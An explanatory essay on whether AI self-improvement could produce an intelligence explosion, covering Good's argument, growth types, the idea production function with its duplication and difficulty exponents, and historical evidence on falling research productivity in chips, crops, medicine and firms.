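# Exponential growth, rising difficulty and bottlenecks in AI self-improvement

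## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its missing premise

An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in artificial intelligence (AI) in which each generation of AI systems takes less time to build a better one. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which an AI system supplies some of the skill and effort needed to build its successor, which then helps to build the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a modest form of it already operates. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that AI systems have found better methods for training other systems, written code for their successors and run experiments to improve them (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The loop could make progress accelerate for a long time, lift it to a higher steady speed, or fade after a few rounds. The outcome depends on how fast the remaining improvements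 get harder and on whether every input to the research can keep pace.

The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism of an intelligence explosion by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI. He named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which argued that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

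### Good's argument in steps

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual work. His argument takes up a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps that Good had compressed (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*), and with those additions it runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
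2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine will design machines better than people can.
4. People designed that machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine can do the same, and so can each machine after it.
6. So there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The argument has a gap between steps 5 and 6. It does not specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how soon it arrives. Chalmers offers a series in which the first generation improves by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in the series is better than its designer, but the improvement levels off about 21 percent above the starting point. The series therefore satisfies steps 1 to 5 without producing an intelligence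 explosion.

Good's argument therefore needs a further premise, that the difficulty of further improvements does not grow faster than the designer's ability. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an AI system does all the design work, that a system twice as capable works twice as fast, and that the first doubling of capability takes two years. The time each later doubling takes then depends on how much work it needs.

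| Work needed for each new doubling | Years taken by the first four doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Progress accelerates |
| Twice as much as for the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Progress keeps a constant percentage rate |
| Three times as much as for the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Progress slows, without ever stopping |

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a version of the case in the table's top row in 1985. As Ord recounts it, AI researchers running on computers double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed and halves the wait for the next doubling. Infinitely many doublings then fit within four years. But Ord also notes that developing faster chips has required more and more labour and capital, which puts the real case lower in the table.

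Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. Proponents have not treated it as settled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known, listed "returns on cognitive reinvestment" among the field's open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, expresses the condition as a rate of return. If the rate is above one, each doubling of research effort produces more than enough progress to bring about the next doubling, and if it is below one, each round produces less progress than the next round needs.

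Sceptics can accept that the thesis holds for a while. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that young fields often enjoy constant or even rising returns, but denies that such returns last while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Chalmers has a partial answer, since he argues that the thesis need not hold forever. If a hundred improvements of a given size would carry AI from just above human ability to far beyond it, the thesis only has to hold for those hundred improvements. So the two sides disagree mainly about how far intelligence can grow before returns fall. Short-run measurements can't decide this. Ord treats strong returns over some stretch as limited evidence for an explosion, and weak returns as limited evidence against one, because later returns can always offset earlier ones.

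Step 3 has a different gap, because Good treats intellectual work as a single thing. Chalmers points out that a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, a "narrow" acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at making AI programs more efficient while the broad abilities that matter to the economy lag behind.

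### Kinds of growth

People often say "exponential" when they mean "fast". The word has an exact meaning, and the argument depends on it.

| Kind of growth | Rule | First six values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Add 1 at each step | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Power-law | Square the number of the step | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 |
| Exponential | Double at each step | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Faster than exponential | Multiply by 2, then by 4, then by 8, and so on | 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024, 32,768 |

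Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Under power-law growth, the value is proportional to a fixed power of time. If it grows as the square of time (1, 4, 9, 16), the amounts added keep rising (3, 5, 7) while the percentage gain keeps falling (300, 125 and 78 percent). Under exponential growth, the percentage gain and the doubling time stay constant. When growth is faster than exponential, the percentage gain rises. In the toy case above, where each doubling needs three times the work of the last, capability follows a power law, roughly time to the power 1.7.

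A few early measurements will not show which kind of growth is under way. In the table, the squares are larger than the doubling series from the second step to the sixth, and fall behind only at the seventh (49 against 64).

"Growth rate" normally means the percentage change per unit of time, and Thorstad warns against confusing it with absolute change. By this measure, going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4, so exponential growth does not accelerate. It can also be slower than it sounds. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad also warns that when growth does accelerate, the acceleration may not last. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity by 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

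Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, power-law growth bends towards the horizontal, and anything faster than exponential bends upwards. Some measures are already logarithmic. Ord's example is the Elo rating of chess players, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, and both descriptions of its progress are correct. A claim that AI is growing exponentially therefore means little unless the measure is specified. Chalmers similarly concedes that if Good's argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, so a defender has to pick a scale that fits what people ordinarily mean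 by "far more intelligent".

### Diminishing returns and elasticity

Diminishing marginal returns means that each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. A student's first hour of revision might add ten marks, the second six and the third three. The student's total still rises, but each extra mark takes more revision time.

Economists measure this kind of responsiveness with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more researchers yields half a percent more progress per year, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, a laboratory must quadruple its researchers to double its pace. Elasticities have no units, so they are useful for comparing inputs as different as people and chips.

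The missing premise is a claim about one particular elasticity. Take the level that AI technology has reached, and the amount by which it improves in a year. Raise the level by one percent, with no extra people or chips, and see what happens to the yearly improvement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- If the yearly improvement rises by more than one percent, the growth rate goes up as the technology advances.
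- If it rises by exactly one percent, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.
- If it rises by less than one percent, the growth rate falls.

Diminishing returns at one point in the loop do not determine the outcome, because a better technology can affect further progress in more than one way. Suppose that better algorithms contribute 0.4 directly, since researchers build on them, and another 0.8 by making AI researchers more capable. Although each number is below one, they add up to 1.2, so growth accelerates. Economists' growth equation separates the parts of such a total, including the drag from rising difficulty.

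### Rising difficulty, bottlenecks and ceilings

Critics of the intelligence explosion argument argue that self-improvement faces "limits" or "diminishing returns". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites one of them, the AI researcher François Chollet. Those terms cover three separate ways that self-improvement can slow down, each of which calls for a different remedy.

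Rising difficulty means that each step takes more effort than the one before. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, then to days or weeks. He attributes the difficulty to the pond, so an AI system would face it too. But extra effort still catches fish, so rising difficulty alone does not refute Good's argument. AI adds research effort, and the open question is whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty.

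A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole output because other inputs cannot replace it. If a restaurant's only oven is full, another cook won't increase the number of chickens it can roast, but a second oven will. This is true even if chickens are no harder to roast than before. In AI research, the bottleneck may be computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if research needs both thinking and computing power, and neither can replace the other, then a large increase in AI thinking will produce little extra progress without enough machines to test the ideas.

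Something that has reached its ceiling can't be improved further. A bakery that throws away a tenth of its bread can save at most that tenth, however many clever people work on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel (a small program that does basic calculations on a chip) that runs at 50 percent efficiency. No one can more than double its efficiency.

The limits on AI improvement lie at very different levels, and an intelligence explosion might stop at a low one. Ord mentions limits on what silicon chips can do, on what neural networks can do, on what the available training data can teach, and on intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to come anywhere near the physical limits. If he is right, the highest limits are far above human intelligence, but that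 doesn't establish which limit AI would reach first.

Rising difficulty, bottlenecks and ceilings all flatten a curve of progress, so the curve alone does not show which of them is the cause. Adding effort would help to tell them apart. Extra effort produces some progress against rising difficulty and none at a ceiling. At a bottleneck, the result depends on whether the extra effort includes the scarce input.

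### From faster research to infinite growth

In discussions of self-improvement, people easily conflate four claims, none of which implies the next: that AI speeds up research, that AI does all the research, that progress accelerates by itself, and that capability becomes infinite.

AI may speed up research while people still do most of the work, and even a huge speed-up need not produce acceleration. Ord imagines a single, permanent speed-up that makes research ten times faster. The world would then get a decade of progress every year, which he considers dangerous enough, but progress would follow the same curve as before at ten times the speed.

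Full automation means that AI does all the research work. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from a machine that could do this. Cunningham and colleagues object to that inference because ideas may get harder to find or an input may lag. In the bottom row of the toy case, for example, AI does all the design work and progress still slows. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish AI's ability to do the research from its actual use, since AI might match human researchers at equal cost while companies keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. Acceleration does not strictly require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough and AI research labour also becomes cheap enough.

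Self-sustaining acceleration is a growth rate that keeps rising even though outside inputs (people, chips, data) do not grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If a company progresses faster because it has hired more people and bought more chips, it has not shown that its AI sustains the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the training process that suit it, until the parts it cannot improve hold back overall progress. Such a spurt fits the definition only temporarily.

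Infinite growth in finite time is a much stronger claim than faster-than-exponential growth. The sequence 1, 2, 8, 64 and so on grows faster than any exponential, but every term is finite. Growth can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement happen before then, so the rounds must shrink towards zero length quickly enough, as they do in Solomonoff's case. If training and testing a new system always takes at least a week, Ord's analysis rules out infinite growth in finite time, however large the gain per round. He thinks it very unlikely that the rounds can become arbitrarily short.

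Many published models nevertheless do not separate accelerating growth from growth that reaches infinity. Tadepalli acknowledges that the same conditions produce both in his model. Ord attributes this to the form of the equations, which assume that improvement is continuous and that its speed is a fixed power of the current level. Under those two assumptions, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and he takes such curves as describing a limited period.

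Inconsistent use of the term "intelligence explosion" adds to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for reaching infinite capability in finite time. Chalmers, following Good, requires only that machines far surpass human intelligence by building their own successors, which could happen through a finite acceleration if it lasted long enough.

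## How growing research effort races against growing difficulty

Economists describe the race between research effort and rising difficulty with an idea production function, an equation that relates the pace of improvement to how much research is under way and how far the technology has already come. They developed it to explain economic growth, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI.

### The equation, step by step

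For AI, the level of the technology is its algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute (the computing power used to train a model) needed to reach a given capability. A doubles when a better method gets the same result from half the compute. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or between nine and ten doublings of A. Research effort, R, combines people, AI systems doing research work, and computing power for experiments. In the simplest case, R grows only because someone adds people or machines, not because better AI supplies more effort.

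The equation takes three steps to build. In the formulas, dA/dt is how much A rises per year, and ^ means "to the power of".

1. Suppose that progress depends on effort alone, so that twice the effort brings twice the progress. Then dA/dt = R.
2. People who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. An exponent λ (lambda), the duplication exponent, allows for this, and the equation becomes dA/dt = R^λ. In other words, λ is the elasticity of yearly progress with respect to effort.
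3. Ideas already found affect the search for new ones. An exponent β (beta), the difficulty exponent, measures that effect:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Dividing both sides by A turns this into an equation for the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Effort is now in the numerator and difficulty is in the denominator. Each time A doubles, the growth rate produced by the same effort is divided by 2^β. If β is zero, difficulty never rises. A full version of the formula also has a constant multiplier, which only sets the units.

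### Why Jones changed Romer's version

The economist Paul Romer introduced an earlier version of this equation in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). In his version, A was the number of designs for new products, λ was 1 and β was 0. He argued that an engineer today gets more done than one with the same schooling a hundred years ago, because today's engineer can draw on a century of solved problems. Any number of engineers can use the same design at once.

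Romer's equation, however, requires each researcher to produce exactly twice as many new designs when A doubles. A fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage rate of growth forever only if this holds. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that theory could not establish whether research opportunities were running out. He chose the proportional form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities were running out.

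In Romer's version, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, so exponential population growth would make the growth rate itself grow exponentially. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that income per person in the United States grew by 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95 percent a year from 1950 to 1994. The growth rate rose only slightly, while the number of researchers rose many times over. Jones kept the rest of Romer's structure but let β be greater than zero, so that extra researchers could go into offsetting extra difficulty.

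Other economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, tried to defend Romer's β of zero by proposing that a larger economy has more kinds of product, which spreads the extra researchers out. The number working on each product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, growth accelerates again, and if it rises faster, research effort per product falls until products stop improving. Later work on individual products and firms also found positive values of β, which is hard to reconcile with this proposal.

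### When effort stays fixed

Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and machines constant. R^λ is then a fixed number, k, and the equation is dA/dt = k × A^(1 − β). Multiplying both sides by A^(β − 1) leaves k alone on the right, and the left side becomes the yearly rise in A^β, divided by β. A^β therefore rises by the same amount every year, although the growth of A may speed up or slow down.

Each time A doubles, A^β grows by a factor of 2^β, so each doubling requires an increase in A^β that is 2^β times as large as the one before. Because A^β increases by the same amount each year, each doubling also takes 2^β times as long as the last. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes one year.

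| β | Years taken by each of the first five doublings | Years for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8, 4 | 75 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | about 350,000 |

This makes the phrase "exponentially more effort" precise. With β at 1, each doubling takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before, so the effort required rises exponentially with the number of doublings. The effort needed for the next doubling is proportional to A^β, so it rises as a power of A rather than exponentially with A, and much more slowly when β is small.

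With fixed effort and a positive β, A never stops growing and follows a power law, roughly time to the power 1/β. It grows as the square of time when β is 0.5, linearly when β is 1, and as the square root of time when β is 2. The three rows of the earlier toy case correspond to β values of 0, 1 and about 1.6. Progress was faster there because the improving AI did the work instead of a fixed human staff.

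### When effort grows

Now let effort grow at a steady rate. A can keep a constant growth rate only if R^λ / A^β stays constant, which means that the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

In an economy or a laboratory, A's growth tends towards this rate by itself. If A grows faster than this, difficulty rises faster than research effort and growth slows. If A grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

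The ratio λ / β is the returns to research, r. Under steady growth, A doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To keep each doubling of A from taking longer than the last, a laboratory must therefore multiply its effort by 2^(1/r) each time. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, then r is 0.5 and the laboratory must quadruple its effort for each doubling of A.

A company that doubles its effort every year can therefore make steady exponential progress even as its research productivity collapses. If λ and β are both 1, A also doubles every year, and its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which doesn't show the fall in productivity. After ten years, each percentage point of growth takes 1,024 times as much effort as it did at the start. Computer chips are the best-known case. Their density grew by about 35 percent a year for half a century, but Jones (2021) reports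 in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that each doubling took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as in the early 1970s.

The effect of rising difficulty becomes visible when effort stops growing. In the next table, λ is again 1, and effort doubles every year until the pace of progress is steady, then stays at the level it has reached.

| β | Doubling time of A while effort doubles yearly | Next three doublings after effort stops growing |
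|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 7, 10 and 14 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 4.3, 17 and 69 years |

In the scenario in the table's first row, an observer might need a year or more to notice any change, but at a β of 2 the slowdown is obvious within the first doubling.

A one-off increase in effort works the same way in the other direction. If a company doubles its staff once, progress speeds up immediately, but rising difficulty then brings the growth rate back to its old path. The level of A still ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been.

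A temporary rise in growth can last a long time. Jones considers an economy whose growth rate has been pushed from its long-run level of 1 percent up to 2 percent. The growth rate falls halfway back to 1 percent in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2. These times shrink in proportion as growth gets faster, so the 203 years would be about four for a technology that grows fifty times as fast as Jones's economy.

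Some sources of growth in research effort are limited. US income per person has grown by 2% a year since the 1950s. Jones estimates that population growth supplied only about 0.3 percentage points of this, a rising share of people in research about 0.7, and longer schooling about 0.5, though he calls these figures rough. The share of people in research cannot exceed the whole workforce, and years of schooling cannot rise forever, so growth could slow markedly even if λ and β stay the same.

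### Why ideas get harder or easier to find

The value of β is a net result of forces that pull in opposite directions. Some of them raise it:

- Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. This is Thorstad's unstocked fishing pond.
- New researchers must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and the more there is to know, the later they start or the narrower they specialise. This burden falls on people, each of whom learns from scratch. A trained AI model can be copied.
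- An improvement of a fixed size is a smaller percentage of a larger total. If every idea added the same amount to A, β would be 1 even though ideas came as easily as ever.

Other forces make new ideas easier to find. Romer's engineer benefits from a century of solved problems, and researchers can combine ideas, so each new one gives later researchers more to work with. Better tools also speed up the search. For example, a training method that needs half the compute lets a laboratory run twice as many training experiments on the same chips.

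People often say that ideas are "getting harder to find" whenever β is above zero, which covers two different cases. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help on balance, so each researcher adds more to A than a predecessor did, but the addition is a smaller percentage of A. When β is above 1, past discoveries make further progress harder, and each researcher adds less than a predecessor in absolute terms. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1, and at about 0.2 for computer chips, so the economy falls in the second case and chips in the first.

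If the helpful forces outweigh the others, β is negative and a fixed staff makes progress at an accelerating rate. In the table for fixed effort, infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years when β is −0.5. Jones excludes negative values by assumption. A negative β might still describe a young field for a while, since the exponents need not stay constant. Most users of the equation assume they do, but Cunningham and colleagues do not. A new approach can also provide new easy ideas. For example, the chess program Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers began using a neural network to evaluate positions.

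### Why data rarely separate duplication from difficulty

λ and β both describe diminishing returns, but λ concerns crowding at one moment and β concerns depletion over time. The difference shows up when the same amount of work takes place on different schedules. Suppose that λ is 0.5. A hundred researchers working for one year then raise A^β by only about a third as much as ten researchers working for ten years. With λ at 1, the two schedules produce the same result.

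Such a comparison is seldom possible, because effort and technology have mostly grown together. Suppose that effort has grown by 10 percent a year and A by 5 percent. That fixes r at 0.5, but any λ and β in that ratio fit the record equally well. Different pairs of values give different predictions for what happens once effort and A stop growing at these steady rates.

| λ | β | Growth rate of A just after a sudden tenfold rise in effort | Years until growth halves if effort stops growing |
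|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 percent a year | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 percent a year | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 8 percent a year | 50 |

This gap is serious for AI because if AI systems suddenly add a large amount of research effort, the immediate effect depends on λ itself, which cannot be determined from decades of steady growth.

The problem of telling λ from β is severe in real data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examined a widely used series on US research effort and productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital). The two had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly figures carried about as much information for separating λ from β as three uncorrelated ones. The best-fit estimates were 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51). The ratio λ/β was estimated far more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of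 0.06, provided that λ is positive.

That proviso matters because Erdil and colleagues could not statistically reject the possibility that λ is zero, in which case the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Steady growth alongside rising effort would then be no evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. It might instead mean that the series counts the wrong people, or leaves out better equipment and discoveries borrowed from neighbouring fields. Few would doubt that research drives technology, but it is much less certain that this measure captures the research that mattered, and the estimate of β depends on whether it does.

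Stockfish gave a cleaner result. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of game-based tests that its developers completed each day, and compared it with 255 readings of the program's efficiency. The two series were much less correlated than those in the US data, so the exponents could be estimated separately, with λ at about 0.39 and β at about 0.48, which puts r at about 0.83. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55 percent a year) by that of effort (23 percent) would have given 2.4, almost three times as much, but that method is reliable only when growth has settled into its steady pattern. Even the better estimate has a weakness, because developers may test more when the program looks easy to improve, in which case promising progress causes effort as well as the reverse.

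Older studies differ even on the sign of β. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates that range from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research effort and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing ideas.

The second exponent is 1 − β, so the range in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* implies values of β from −0.44 to 0.98. Some of the disagreement may come from how ideas are measured, because several of these studies count patents as ideas, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter what a patent count means.

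The data for AI itself are even thinner. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run figure for efficiency growth, a doubling every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and had to combine it with prior assumptions about the exponents. Their 90 percent range for r ran from 0.8 to 2.4, a factor of three. The ranges for λ (0.3 to 6.0) and β (0.2 to 4.1) each spanned a factor of about twenty.

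## What the history of science and technology shows

Estimates of β for a whole economy are still open to Young and Peretto's objection that the extra researchers may have spread out over extra products. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by following individual technologies and companies for decades. It found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply in computer chips, farming, medicine and business.

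Sceptics of an intelligence explosion cite these figures as a reason to expect self-improvement to fade. But as Thorstad concedes, many models used to argue for an explosion already include falling research productivity.

### How to measure research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ten researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and it later takes forty to do the same, productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

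Counting the researchers is hard because many of the figures are budgets, which also pay for equipment. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided each budget by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Bui (2025) explains in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a set of slides named after the paper, that uncorrected budgets would exaggerate the growth in effort, because skilled wages rise as technology improves and the same team costs more every decade.

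With λ set at 1, research productivity under this definition is proportional to 1 / A^β, so it stays constant only in Romer's case, where β is 0.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bui reproduces the paper's main tables, from which these results come.

| Technology | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistor density | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
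| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Rose 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Wheat, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Rose 6-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Rose 1.7-fold | Rose about 1.7-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | Years of life saved | Rose 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |
| Cancer, all publications | Years of life saved | Rose 3.5-fold | Fell 1.2-fold |
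| Listed US firms followed for four decades | Growth in sales | Rose 14-fold | Fell 40-fold |

For chips, research productivity fell by the same factor as research effort rose, because density kept growing at the same rate. Corn's productivity fell by more than its effort rose, because yields were growing less than half as fast at the end of the period as at the start, despite 23 times the effort. Cotton is an exception, but only on the broader count of research, which includes pesticides. Counting seed research alone, cotton's productivity fell almost fourfold. The broader count also reduces corn's fall from 52-fold to 12-fold.

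The medical figures are calculated differently because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade, so a percentage growth rate would make little sense. Bloom and colleagues instead counted the years of life saved by lower death rates from each disease, and used the number of publications or clinical trials as a measure of research effort. A fall in productivity here means that each publication or trial saved fewer years of life than before, in absolute terms. But the productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it declined, according to MIT Sloan's account of an earlier version of the study. Ideas in a field may therefore become easier to find for a while.

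Drug research has also become less productive per dollar. According to figures Thorstad cites, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. These figures include the cost of satisfying regulators, which may have risen for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas.

The company data cover more of the economy but measure ideas less reliably, because a firm's sales can stall when a rival takes its customers. They do help with one doubt about the method, which estimates the number of scientists by dividing budgets by wages. When Bloom and colleagues counted scientists directly, using data from the US Census of Manufacturing, research productivity still fell by 6 percent a year.

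### Why chips have the lowest difficulty exponent

Research productivity fell faster each year for chips than for the economy as a whole. Yet β is far lower for chips, because it measures how much harder research gets per unit of progress, and chips progressed extremely fast. When growth is steady and λ is 1, β equals the yearly rate of decline in research productivity divided by the yearly growth rate of the technology.

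| | Computer chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the technology | 35 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Yearly fall in research productivity | 6.8 percent | 5.1 percent |
| β | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Time per doubling | 2 years | 46 years |
| Effort per doubling, compared with the last | 1.14 times | 10.5 times |

Each doubling in chips took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. But there were more than twenty doublings in 43 years, so the research needed per doubling grew roughly 18-fold. At the rate in the table, the economy as a whole would take more than 43 years to complete one doubling, and each doubling takes more than ten times as much research as the one before.

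The low β also helps to explain why chip companies spent so much. Bui recounts the paper's reasoning that it is worth expanding research fastest where difficulty rises least for each unit of progress. Research effort therefore depends partly on its returns. A steady curve such as Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, depends on companies' willingness to keep paying for the next doubling, so it is not evidence that rising effort and rising difficulty would balance at that pace whatever companies did.

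These values of β assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, both would halve, but the returns to research, r, would still be about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. These fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold between growing and shrinking rounds of progress in Tadepalli's account. Any argument from "the history of technology" to the future of AI therefore depends on which technology AI research will resemble.

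### Disputes over the evidence

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the working paper by Bloom and colleagues, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the paper's measure but questions why that measure should be the benchmark. For example, a researcher in 2014 added far less to chip density in percentage terms than one in 1971, but more than a hundred thousand times as much in absolute terms, because density had grown about three-million-fold. The percentage matters for an intelligence explosion because the question is whether each doubling takes longer than the last.

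Ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. Research effort in their cases typically grew by 5 to 7 percent a year, so it doubled every ten to fifteen years. For productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate of each technology would also have had to double every ten to fifteen years, and nobody has observed that. Underestimating growth by a fixed percentage point would barely change the trend. The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Their estimates for chips range from 5-fold to 26-fold, depending on which companies' research they counted and how they measured progress, and reach 347-fold when they counted only Intel's research.

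The blog Nintil takes the Intel figure as a sign that some companies may have become worse at research, while the ideas stayed as easy to find as before. This might account for part of the decline in chips. It cannot account for corn or heart disease, although other institutions may have deteriorated there. Bui lists several ways in which this could happen:

- Established companies may spend on patents that keep competitors out, which counts as research but adds little to the technology.
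- Regulators may demand more work before they approve a product.
- Governments may have cut the basic research that supplies later inventions.

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* also accepts that returns to research spending have fallen but denies that ideas have become harder to find. For AI, the cause of the decline matters as much as its size, because AI systems will face the same difficulty as people in a depleted field but won't necessarily be slowed by a pharmaceutical company's paperwork.

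The findings of Bloom and colleagues also may not apply to AI, because they mostly studied established technologies and AI is young. Research productivity can rise for a decade, as it did in cancer research. They also could not measure everything that feeds into research, such as discoveries borrowed from neighbouring fields. They reply that a shrinking supply of borrowed discoveries is one of the ways research becomes less productive. That is reasonable for forecasting economic growth but less helpful for isolating β, because a field could slow down when its neighbours do, even if its own problems are no harder than before.

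Later work has not settled the matter. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on US productivity. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) still treats the decline as disputed because ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or inventions may have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. It counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity, and they do not rise and fall together.

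Other studies measure how disruptive innovations are, and *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) catalogues them. In an early one, published in 2017, Funk and Owen-Smith examined 2.9 million US patents granted between 1977 and 2005. They used an index that is high when later inventors cite a patent without citing the older work behind it, and found that the average patent had become less disruptive. This finding is distinct from that of Bloom and colleagues. For example, a small refinement that halves the cost of training a model would score low for disruption but would double A.

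### Chollet's argument from linear progress

Some sceptics argue from history without estimating β at all. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, made such a case about science, and in a second essay in 2017 he extended it to civilisation as a whole. The argument has five steps:

1. Science already improves itself. Each discovery gives later researchers a better understanding of their field and new tools to work with.
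2. Its resources have grown exponentially. By Chollet's figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century.
3. Progress has nevertheless been roughly linear. In Chollet's judgement, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less.
4. So discoveries must be getting harder fast enough to cancel out both the better tools and the extra scientists.
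5. A self-improving AI is the same kind of process. It would stagnate unless its computing power kept growing exponentially, and even then its progress might be only linear.

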